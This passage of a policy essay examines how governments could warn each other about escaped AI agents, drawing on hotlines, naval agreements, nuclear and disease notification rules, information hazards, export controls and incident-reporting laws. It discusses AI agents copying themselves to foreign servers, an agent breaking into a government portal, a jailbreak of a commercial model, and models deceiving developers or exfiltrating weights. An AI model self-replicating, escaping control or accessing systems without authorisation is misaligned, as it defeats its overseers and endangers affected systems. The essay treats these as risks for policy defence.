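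The exchange most like an AI warning came on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American surveillance ship, and killed 34 people. For over an hour the Americans did not know who was responsible, and the defence secretary suspected the Soviets. Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were not joining the war. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack, passed the news to Egypt. A government with an escaped AI would similarly need to explain an unplanned event before a rival misread it.

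Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, partly because leaders can exchange messages faster than the people who normally inform them can report. For example, a Soviet intelligence officer had instructions to sound out an American official about Soviet intervention, but they met too late to affect the leaders' exchange. An AI warning sent straight to a president could cause the same problem if it arrived before technical staff had worked out what it meant.

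Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. According to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*, leaders have also used it to protest, as President Carter did over Afghanistan in 1979 and President Obama did over alleged Russian interference in the 2016 election. History.com's *Was there really a red telephone hotline during the Cold War* finds no evidence that the line ever averted a nuclear disaster. But it cost little, and the Liberty exchange alone may have justified it.

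### Two navies that kept meeting

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly bumped each other's ships and flew mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes of an American aircraft carrier, killing everyone on the bomber. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in May 1972, bans specific acts, such as simulating attacks or shining lights at the other side's bridge. It also requires an annual meeting to review what has gone wrong. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs negotiated it in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that the Soviet government had taken more than two years to accept the invitation to talk.

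*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the US–Soviet agreement. Relations were also improving then, so we can't credit the agreement with the whole drop. The years when relations were bad are better evidence of its effect.

In April 1980, a few months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the Incidents at Sea agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County. According to Winkler (2022), *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. A legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and that the Soviets might treat a postponement as a breach. The American delegation went on schedule but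 turned down lavish outings, while its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The agreement faced a harder test in 1983, when the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage of a Korean airliner the Soviet Union had shot down. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), the United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped. Winkler quotes an American delegate who thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because it set the navy apart from the rest of the armed forces. An AI safety institute that dealt directly with a foreign counterpart might have a similar reason to keep the exchange going.

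The agreement did not end dangerous behaviour. Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* mentions over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972.

The main difficulty in copying this agreement for AI is that it works largely through complaints, which depend on the affected country noticing the incident. Both crews can see a near-collision, but nobody in Australia noticed OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal.

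### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off at a Swedish nuclear plant and Sweden had started asking questions. Five months later, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which took effect the following month. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

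Several rules in the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) would suit AI. The convention covers accidents at private companies as well as state facilities. A government must give notice even if a release is only likely, and must pass on whatever it knows so far, including the "assumed or established cause". It then has to send updates and answer questions from affected countries. Each government names a contact point that is available at all times. If the American government knew about the breach at OpenAI, such rules would not have allowed it to stay silent while the company investigated for a further 29 days.

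The convention's list of facilities and activities leaves out nuclear weapons, so a government can choose whether to report an accident with one. An AI agreement would probably leave out secret military projects too, although they may be the ones neighbours most need to hear about.

The threshold also makes it easier for governments to stay silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. French and German scientists traced it to the southern Urals region, but Russia denied that its nuclear facilities there were responsible, and no government ever reported an accident. The levels elsewhere in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could argue that the duty to notify did not apply.

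### SARS, Covid and the cost of speaking up

The first known SARS patients fell ill in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad. The disease killed almost 800 people. China broke no rule by waiting, because the International Health Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

Governments replaced that list with a test that could catch a new disease. A health ministry must now notify the WHO of any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. The WHO can also act on news reports or tips, and a government must give a first answer to the WHO's questions within 24 hours.

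The revised rules worked only partly for Covid-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on a Wuhan government website. The WHO asked China about it the next day and got a reply on 3 January. By then, the rest of the world knew something was wrong. But Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. In the meantime, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. So a government can send a first notice fairly promptly and still withhold the most important fact. OpenAI's email about a "security vulnerability" had a similar effect, though this was probably not deliberate.

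South Africa followed the regulations in November 2021, when it reported the Omicron variant of the virus to the WHO within days of its scientists identifying it. Dozens of countries then restricted travel from southern Africa, and South Africa complained that they were punishing it for good science. Under the regulations, governments must not restrict travel more than the risk requires, but nobody can enforce this. If a country reports a rogue AI, others could likewise block its companies' products.

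### The call that China declined

The United States and China have had a maritime safety agreement since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Both have been weakest during crises. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Pedrozo reports that officials held a special meeting under the agreement five months after the collision.

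The 2023 balloon incident resembles a possible AI emergency more closely. In late January a Chinese balloon drifted into American airspace. Once the story was public, China said the balloon was a civilian weather airship blown off course, while the United States said it was spying. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, later saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for talking.

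The call came too late to be an early warning, though China's refusal to take it gets most of the attention. A Chinese message a week earlier, saying that a balloon had gone astray and where it was heading, would have been more useful. If the Chinese account was true, early notice might have made it credible. Early notice might do the same for a government's truthful account of an escaped AI agent.

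The technology was not at fault. China had already cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, including those under the 1998 agreement, to protest against the US House speaker's visit to Taiwan. Some Chinese strategists also think crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. This view is coherent, and it means better equipment alone won't get China to answer the telephone. The United States took a different approach in 1980, when it kept the naval meeting and dropped only some of the socialising.

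Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 negotiations, opposes copying the Soviet agreement with China. Some of his reasons concern naval prestige and the law of the sea. Another is that an agreement between navies would not have covered the two Chinese cargo ships that helped obstruct an American surveillance vessel in 2009. An AI agreement limited to government systems would similarly leave out the companies behind nearly all the known incidents.

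### Computer emergency teams

In November 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up a team to coordinate responses to such incidents. Most countries now have a similar national team. If one team sees an attack coming from servers in another country, it can ask its counterpart there to find the owner and have the servers cleaned or disconnected. These exchanges happen every day and rarely involve ministers.

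In 2007, hostile traffic flooded Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites for about three weeks, and foreign counterparts helped Estonia's computer emergency response team block it. Russia, however, refused a formal legal request to help find the people responsible. The Chinese, Japanese and South Korean teams have held regular joint meetings since the early 2010s, despite their governments' quarrels. But politics can still interfere, as in 2022, when the teams' main international association suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after the invasion of Ukraine.

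These teams are the closest thing to an existing network for warnings about escaped AI. They could act on the technical part of a warning, such as the addresses of infected machines, but they are less prepared for the nontechnical parts. Services Australia was similarly unprepared when it treated a break-in by a foreign company's AI as an ordinary website flaw.

### Features of the arrangements that people used

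The United States and the Soviet Union had both the hotline and the naval agreement during their rivalry. Their navies met every year, but their leaders went years at a time without using the hotline. The two arrangements served different purposes, which limits the comparison, and six arrangements are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature. Still, some features recur among the arrangements that people used.

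The naval and disease arrangements have triggers that junior staff can recognise. A naval officer can tell whether a ship has simulated an attack, and a health official can answer the four questions used to decide whether to report an event. If the trigger is an "emergency", a leader has to decide whether there is one, and will also consider how the message looks. Paul Triolo's proposed trigger for AI warnings, unauthorised access by an AI agent, is similarly easy to recognise.

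It also helps if the people at each end have met. At the first naval review, in 1973, an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. Admiral Weinel, who led the American side, told his angry counterpart that the Americans had not finished searching it. The Soviet admiral took this for candour and praised Weinel's honesty to others. At the review, the two sides also extended the agreement to merchant ships. Few AI specialists in the American and Chinese governments have had a similar chance to get to know each other.

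Routine messages keep a hotline working. Washington and Moscow took turns sending a test message every hour, roughly a quarter of a million in total during the Cold War. The Americans sent the rules of golf, partly to exercise the Soviet translators, and the Soviets sent passages on ancient machinery. The tests mattered because accidents did cut the cable, once when a Finnish farmer ploughed through it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a similar habit of talking. Once the AI incident channel exists, the two governments could practise on harmless cases, such as an AI agent that probed a public website but did no damage.

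Protection from blame is the rarest feature of these arrangements. The US-Soviet naval reviews came closest to providing it, because officers raised complaints in private and both sides changed their behaviour. The Soviets stopped some kinds of harassment, and the Americans changed how their pilots approached Soviet bombers. South Africa had no such protection when it reported the Omicron variant in 2021.

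Detection by others has probably been the most effective pressure on reluctant governments. Radiation alarms in Sweden ended the Soviet silence over Chernobyl, and rumours abroad put pressure on China over SARS. But both governments waited until the news was getting out, so detection by others shortens a cover-up more reliably than it produces an early warning.

### Where AI is different

That pressure would be weaker for AI. Radiation crosses borders and sick travellers arrive at hospitals, so other countries can find out for themselves. An escaped model running on rented servers looks much like any other customer's program. Victims may notice break-ins, and researchers who collect public reports may spot a pattern, but a copy that does nothing conspicuous could go undetected for months. Data centre inspections, which some treaty proposals include, would help find some of these copies. Because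 governments can't assume that another country will reveal an escape that goes unreported, an AI arrangement has to give them stronger reasons to report than the older arrangements did.

Private companies also hold most of the facts about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a roundtable of over 60 specialists. Participants noted that governments developed and controlled nuclear weapons, while companies develop AI, mainly for commercial use. They doubted that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would fit, and the report suggests smaller steps, including ways to report incidents. The nuclear convention covers private operators, but a national regulator already licenses and inspects them. To notify each other of AI accidents "forthwith", governments would therefore need laws requiring companies to report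 to their own government first.

AI incidents could also develop faster than the older rules require governments to report them. Under the health regulations, a government can take 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it. In Palisade's experiment, an AI agent had working copies of itself in three foreign countries in under three hours. A rule requiring governments to report "forthwith", with round-the-clock staff and permission to send incomplete information, would suit AI better than a fixed three-day limit.

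Faster communication is not always better, however. One participant at the roundtable observed that slow, human communication can calm a nuclear crisis, and in 1967 hotline messages moved faster than leaders' advisers could keep up with. In a rogue AI incident, technical staff could exchange addresses and shutdown requests within minutes while leaders took more time to decide what to say about blame.

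AI is easier to deal with than radiation or a virus in one respect, because an early warning could stop some of the harm at its source if it contains enough technical detail to act on. A company that receives the address of an infected server can disconnect it at once, whereas nobody can retrieve a radioactive cloud.

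## What can be shared without spreading dangerous knowledge

A recipient usually needs technical detail to act on a warning about a rogue AI, but the same detail could help someone do harm. Specialists call true information whose spread could itself cause harm an information hazard. A warning can be hazardous in three ways:

- **The recipient may learn how to build something harmful.** A full account of how an agent managed to copy itself would be a set of instructions for anyone who wanted another one.
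- **The recipient may learn of a weakness it can exploit.** If OpenAI had published the flaw in Australia's Medicare portal while the portal was still online, any criminal could have used it.
- **The recipient may learn a secret about a company or a state.** For example, a notice might reveal that an unreleased model exists, or that an intelligence agency can read traffic on a particular network.

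A flaw stops being dangerous once the owners of the affected systems have fixed it, so withholding it for a few days may be enough. Instructions for a self-replicating agent could stay dangerous for years. An interception method is useful to a rival's spies but not to most other recipients.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that an AI company can't take back information it has released, but can always release later what it holds back now. They think this is a reason for caution when the effects are uncertain. But they were writing about research papers and models, and the argument is weaker in an emergency, because a government that hears about a spreading AI two days late can't get those two days back. Their more useful point for warnings is that sharing isn't "all or nothing", since the sender can choose which facts to release,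 to whom and when.

### What rivals could safely work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether cooperation in each of four research areas would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information about other technology, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage. The table summarises the findings.

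| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for a rival | Exposure of secrets | Opportunity for sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable, if checks cover only what both sides already know | Possible, for example during inspections | A hidden flaw could let a rival fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Very little | Very little | Avoidable, by leaving out national security topics | None directly, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
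| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Less likely, because both sides get the same tools | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or tampering with software |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Possible, if testers share ways to draw out a model's best performance | High for cyberattack tests, low for tests of bias | Low for a shared set of questions, higher for joint testing |

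Verification mechanisms check claims that somebody has already made, such as a developer's claim that it trained a model on a certain dataset. An inspector who confirms this claim learns much less than one who makes an open-ended search of the developer's data. Bucknall and colleagues compare this approach to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries could fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still notice how its owners protect it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the checking tools openly and paying people to find faults, so that hidden flaws are harder to plant.

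Protocols are written procedures and standards. They seem suitable because the two sides would mostly be writing down what both already know. One example is a standard for AI incidents, which would define what counts as an incident and set out what information to share, with whom, and how serious an incident must be to require reporting.

Evaluations are harder to share because a good test of a dangerous ability has to draw that ability out. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A tester can use such an instruction to find out what a model can do, but a rival can also use it to get better results from its own model.

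Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation on evaluations or infrastructure. They didn't try to measure the benefits of cooperating in any area, so an activity could be safe but useless, like a shared definition that nobody applies. Their analysis applies to warnings too. Two rivals could agree on the format of a notice without revealing much, since the format is a protocol. They could also design the notice so that the recipient can check its main claims on machines it already controls.

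### Sorting information into three groups

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with an international network of similar bodies. If sharing something would build trust, agreement or skills, she asks whether it could contain a company's sensitive information, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it by default. If either answer is clearly yes, they should withhold it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide everything else case by case.

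| Group | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| "No Brainers": share by default | Definitions of an AI incident; standards for tests and risk management; testing software; lessons about running an institute |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research results; forecasts of what AI will be able to do; detailed test methods; test results for a model already on the market |
| "High Trust": withhold from the network | Reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies; access to unreleased models and their test results; model weights |

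The definition of an incident is among the easiest things to share safely, while a detailed report of an incident at a leading AI company is among the hardest. Thurnherr worries that such a report would show thieves how to steal a model. She also thinks it could prepare other countries for the misuse of a stolen model, and suggests that the institutes might share less detailed versions.

Another reason for caution is that companies may stop voluntarily giving an institute information if it passes on their secrets. Thurnherr notes that this would matter less if institutes gained the power to demand the information. A law requiring companies to report incidents could therefore make it easier for a government to warn others.

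These categories are too broad for an emergency, because a single incident report might contain a harmless date, a company secret and an unfixed flaw. Thurnherr herself wants later researchers to divide the categories more finely. A sender could apply the same two questions to each line of a notice.

### A notice taken line by line

Suppose an American company discovers that a copy of its unreleased model is running without authorization on 50 servers across the United States, two allied countries and a rival. The table suggests what the US government could tell the public, the allies and the rival.

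| Field | Public | Allies | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | The date of discovery | When the activity started and was last seen | The same, rounded if the exact time would reveal a source |
| Places affected | The number of countries | Addresses of servers in the ally's own territory | Addresses of servers in the rival's own territory |
| Signs of activity | A general description | Detailed patterns to search for | Patterns that would appear in the rival's own records |
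| Model identity | The developer's name | The developer, the model and a digital fingerprint of its files | The developer and the fingerprint |
| Cause | Confirmed facts only | Confirmed facts, plus theories marked as theories | Confirmed facts, including any evidence about whether a person directed it |
| Weights | Whether the copy can run without the developer | The same, plus which local servers hold the weights | The same as allies; no one receives the files |
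| Vulnerability | The fix, once one exists | A temporary workaround, then the fix | A temporary workaround, then the fix |

**The time and signs of activity** help administrators search their own records but reveal little about how to build an AI. If the sender learned the exact minute by intercepting traffic, rounding it to the nearest hour may protect the source. The public description should be vaguer, because an agent with internet access, or a criminal who had taken control of it, could read the description and might then change the agent's behaviour.

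The locations of affected machines are useful mainly to the government that can reach them. A public list of addresses would show other intruders which servers were already open to attack. Each government, whether rival or ally, needs only the addresses in its own territory, although allies might compare lists later.

**Model identity** can be confirmed without revealing how the model works. A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who finds a suspicious file can calculate its code and compare it with the shared one, but nobody can rebuild the model from the code alone. Changing or compressing the file changes the code, so the lack of a match wouldn't prove that the model wasn't on the server. Naming the developer reveals that the company has an unreleased model, but this seems justified because the rival might otherwise think it was under attack.

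**Cause** should be described only briefly in the first message. The developer may suspect a particular step in training, and explaining that step could teach a competitor something valuable. Allies may need this explanation if their own companies train models similarly. The rival mainly needs to know whether anybody directed the agent and what evidence supports the answer.

What to share about **model weights** is the hardest choice. No recipient needs the files, but everyone dealing with the incident needs to know whether the servers hold a complete copy, because the developer can't cut one off remotely. If the servers are in a rival country, officials there would also learn from the warning where to find the company's most valuable property. They could copy the files before switching off the servers, and nobody abroad could check whether they had.

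A company might reasonably want to withhold the location of a single idle copy while it looks for another way to remove it. The case for withholding it is much weaker if the copy is spreading. Each new server gives someone another chance to steal the weights, and the rival will probably find one of the servers without being told. In that case the US government should send the addresses, even though the rival may get the weights.

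Details of a software vulnerability should go first to whoever can repair it. Everyone else can receive a workaround, such as switching off a certain service, that doesn't explain the flaw. Even a workaround gives a skilled attacker a hint about where to look, so the repair has to follow quickly. Governments have little reason to give an ally the full details before a fix exists, unless that ally is helping to write it, because the ally's own spies might exploit the flaw.

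The rival's version could then be short, and might read: "A copy of a model made by this company has been running without authority since Tuesday. Twelve of the servers are in your country, at the addresses below. We have found no evidence that any person directed it. Please isolate the machines, keep their records and tell us whether the files match this fingerprint."

### When the law gets in the way

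The law may prevent a sender from sharing a fact it is willing to share. Officials generally can't pass classified information to a foreign government without permission from the body that controls the information. Intelligence agencies partly avoid this problem by writing reports in two parts, with the sources above a "tear line" and a shareable version below it. The rounded times in the example follow the same idea. Someone with the right authority still has to approve the shareable part, possibly in the middle of the night.

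Trade secret law is only a limited obstacle to sharing this information. In most countries the law protects a company's secret only while the company takes reasonable steps to keep it, so its lawyers may resist sending details of a model to a foreign ministry without a confidentiality agreement. But a fingerprint and a list of addresses do not reveal how the company built the model, and governments could negotiate the agreement in advance for anything more sensitive.

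Export controls may be harder to plan around. American rules can treat sharing technical information with a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026 shows how abruptly such rules can take effect. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first major American use of export control law directly against AI models rather than chips or other hardware.

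*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, the company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days but reserved the right to reimpose them. A similar order during a model's escape could stop some of the engineers who knew the model best from investigating.

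The events behind the order could also discourage companies from telling Washington promptly about flaws in their models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the government's response took the product off the market. Anthropic said that the method was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to inform the US government of any malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

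### China's proposed controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The controls would ban exports of 14 and require official approval for the other 26, according to The Brussels Times' *China to heavily restrict AI export*. KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that the proposal came as Washington and Beijing were making progress on their notification mechanism for AI incidents.

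In answers to reporters reproduced by the Chinese technology site ITHome, China's commerce ministry said the aims of its proposed export curbs included preventing technology from getting out of control or spreading improperly, and keeping AI under human control. It also said China wanted to work with other countries on these dangers. Industrial advantage is probably another motive, since the list includes 12 solar technologies. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*) that the proposal was "more than routine maintenance" and targeted industries where China has a growing edge.

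Several items in the draft are close to what a technical warning might discuss. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code. It would restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities, as well as the core technology of some very large or highly ranked models, including their weights. The ministry said that the controls would not cover products made with a listed technology, so a Chinese company could probably send a foreign victim a sample of malicious code that its agent had written, but explaining how the agent wrote it would be riskier.

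China's draft export controls would still allow much ordinary exchange. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that open-source work, joint research using overseas resources and international standard-setting would qualify for automatic licences. dpa-AFX's *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026) adds that foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. Most of this fits the advice of Bucknall and colleagues, who considered shared standards among the safer areas for rivals to work on together.

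The ministry promised automatic licences for exports of restricted biomedical technologies needed for a public health emergency or humanitarian relief, but it did not mention an exception for AI emergencies. Adding a similar rule for AI incidents would be a small change, and it would show Chinese companies that the government wanted them to help.

Consultation on the draft ended on 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft was published. They must decide for themselves whether a transfer is covered. The rule applies mainly to sales, licences for use abroad and changes of ownership, so an ordinary incident notice probably doesn't need registration. A cautious lawyer might still want to ask the ministry first, so the most likely harm to early warning is a delay of a few days while a company checks that it is allowed to send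 the notice.

Both governments could reduce this delay by approving a list of fields in advance. A company could then send the time, the addresses and a fingerprint immediately, but would still need permission to share anything about how the model works.

### How much caution is worth its cost

One reason to share less is the risk of leaks. Suppose each government that receives a sensitive detail has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent with five recipients and about 45 per cent with 30. Sharing can therefore be unsafe even when most recipients are careful, and a single leak is enough to do harm if the detail is an unrepaired flaw in widely used software.

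A leak can also do harm without containing any instructions. Thurnherr points out that leaked test results could lead a rival towards research it hadn't thought promising. If a leak makes companies report less, sharing a lot of detail in one warning could deprive governments of several later ones.

One reason to share more is that checking a warning for sensitive details delays it. If officials spend six hours removing such details from the example notice, and the number of infected servers doubles every three hours, the 50 servers will have become 200 by the time they send it. Officials may underestimate the harm from this delay because someone is obviously to blame for a leak, whereas few people will ever learn that a slow review let an AI spread.

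A warning with too little detail may also fail to persuade anyone. If Washington told Beijing only that "an AI incident" was under way, Chinese officials could suspect a trick or an attempt to make them reveal what they knew. An address and a fingerprint would give them something to check. Wasil and colleagues argue similarly for openness in research, because outsiders who can see the details may find mistakes the original team missed.

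Secrecy also protects less when the recipient already knows most of what is being withheld. Palisade has published its experiments on self-replicating agents, for example, so telling a rival that such an agent exists reveals little. American and Chinese scientists also work together extensively. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has remained first since.

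Helping a rival to be safer has a nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing secrets about the weapons. The United States benefited because an unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war.

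The arguments for caution are strongest for unrepaired flaws, test methods and explanations of how a model works, and weak for times and local addresses, unless an address leads to stolen weights. An official on night duty could therefore send the basic facts at once and leave the boxes for cause and vulnerability blank until a specialist arrived.

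## How a researcher's finding could reach several governments

Imagine that a security researcher in Canada is cleaning up a hijacked server and finds an AI agent running on it, along with a full set of model weights. The server's records show that the agent arrived from a machine in Germany and has since copied itself to servers in Kenya and China, and the file names suggest that an American company made the model. Canada, Germany, Kenya and China could each order the copy on its territory shut down, and the United States could question the company. The researcher has to get the finding to all five governments and may not know anyone in them.

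*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem inside an AI company. In its fictional scenario, some employees fear that a new system threatens national security, but they don't know whom to contact in the US government or when officials would take them seriously.

### What the law requires once the company knows

A researcher could sensibly start with the company that made the model, which can confirm whether the weights are its own and may have a legal duty to report the escape. An outside researcher has no such duty, and most reporting rules don't give outsiders an official place to send evidence. California is an exception, because its emergency services office must also accept reports from the public.

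| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Whom the recipient may tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models; the code includes cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | EU members, and regulators elsewhere that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU |
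| California's SB 53 | Loss of control or weight theft that causes death or injury, other catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government |
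| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | No duty to tell other countries |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Damage to a network above a set level, whether or not AI caused it | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other networks | The sector's regulator and the police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Higher Chinese authorities; no duty to tell other countries |

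The agent in the Canadian case hasn't injured anyone, so the company might not have to report the incident to California unless the agent had deceived the company. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that California officials judged that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, although OpenAI did notify the European authorities. GovAI adds that the European rules don't require an independent investigation, so regulators may have only the company's account.

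The reporting deadline generally runs from when the company learns of the incident, so a dated email from the researcher makes it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know. But an agent can spread abroad within hours, long before a five-day deadline passes.

No federal law or rule requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. Bills in Congress have stalled. President Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways for the government to receive reports of break-ins and other AI incidents, but it isn't a regulator. So the federal government might first hear about the agent from California's government, the news or a foreign government.

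The European rules do the most to help a report reach other countries. EU officials could share a report with Germany, and with Canada or Kenya if that country had the right confidentiality arrangement with the EU. California's law lets state officials share a report with the US federal government but doesn't mention foreign governments.

China's rules require fast reporting, but they mainly apply to whoever runs the damaged network. If the owner of the Chinese server noticed nothing, nobody would have anything to report. A foreign official who wanted to warn China would also have to decide whom to contact. Delo points out that several agencies share oversight of AI, including the cyberspace regulator and the industry and science ministries, and that some lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work in private institutes that can't demand a company's internal records.

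### The network of AI safety institutes

The researcher could also call Canada's AI safety institute, which belongs to an international network. The other nine members are Australia, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. If Germany is considered represented through the EU, China's is the only one of the five governments in the example outside the network.

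But when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024, its *Mission statement* gave priority to work such as research and testing, and promised to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate". In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

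The new name describes the work fairly well. Members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first joint guidance. The guidance covers how outside testers should choose benchmarks, make results comparable and keep proper logs, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members planned to work on testing agents next. The announcement doesn't mention emergency alerts or a duty officer.

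People who write guidance together get to know each other, so a Canadian official could phone a colleague in Nairobi. That may be the quickest official route in the example, but it would depend on the colleague answering and having some influence with whoever can shut down a Kenyan server. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the first institutes couldn't force a company to pause a model or hand over information, and relied on its goodwill for access. Funding is uneven too. Delo puts the yearly budget of the main American testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

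Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more direct proposal on 28 October 2026. He suggested that interested countries start a small pilot for reporting AI incidents to each other. He spoke at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and what to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that joining would be voluntary and that small groups of countries would develop the tools.

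Wong wanted to include near misses and failures that users notice, because most knowledge about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers. That would suit the Canadian researcher, who is neither a developer nor a government. Wong's model is aviation, where investigators study near misses so that other airlines can avoid them. That approach works well for learning, but countries would need a faster procedure for an agent that is still spreading.

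The October meeting followed up the leaders' September statement, which had asked governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". Neither the United States nor China signed the statement, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. Finland and Norway, which hosted the meeting, promised talks between experts but gave no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

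### What companies could tell each other

The American developer might warn its competitors before it warned any government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have tried out the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers dangerous capabilities, including model autonomy, so it should cover a self-copying agent. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety purposes, such as planning for incidents or detecting abnormal behaviour. Microsoft, for example, could use a warning to search its cloud for the agent but not to improve a product.

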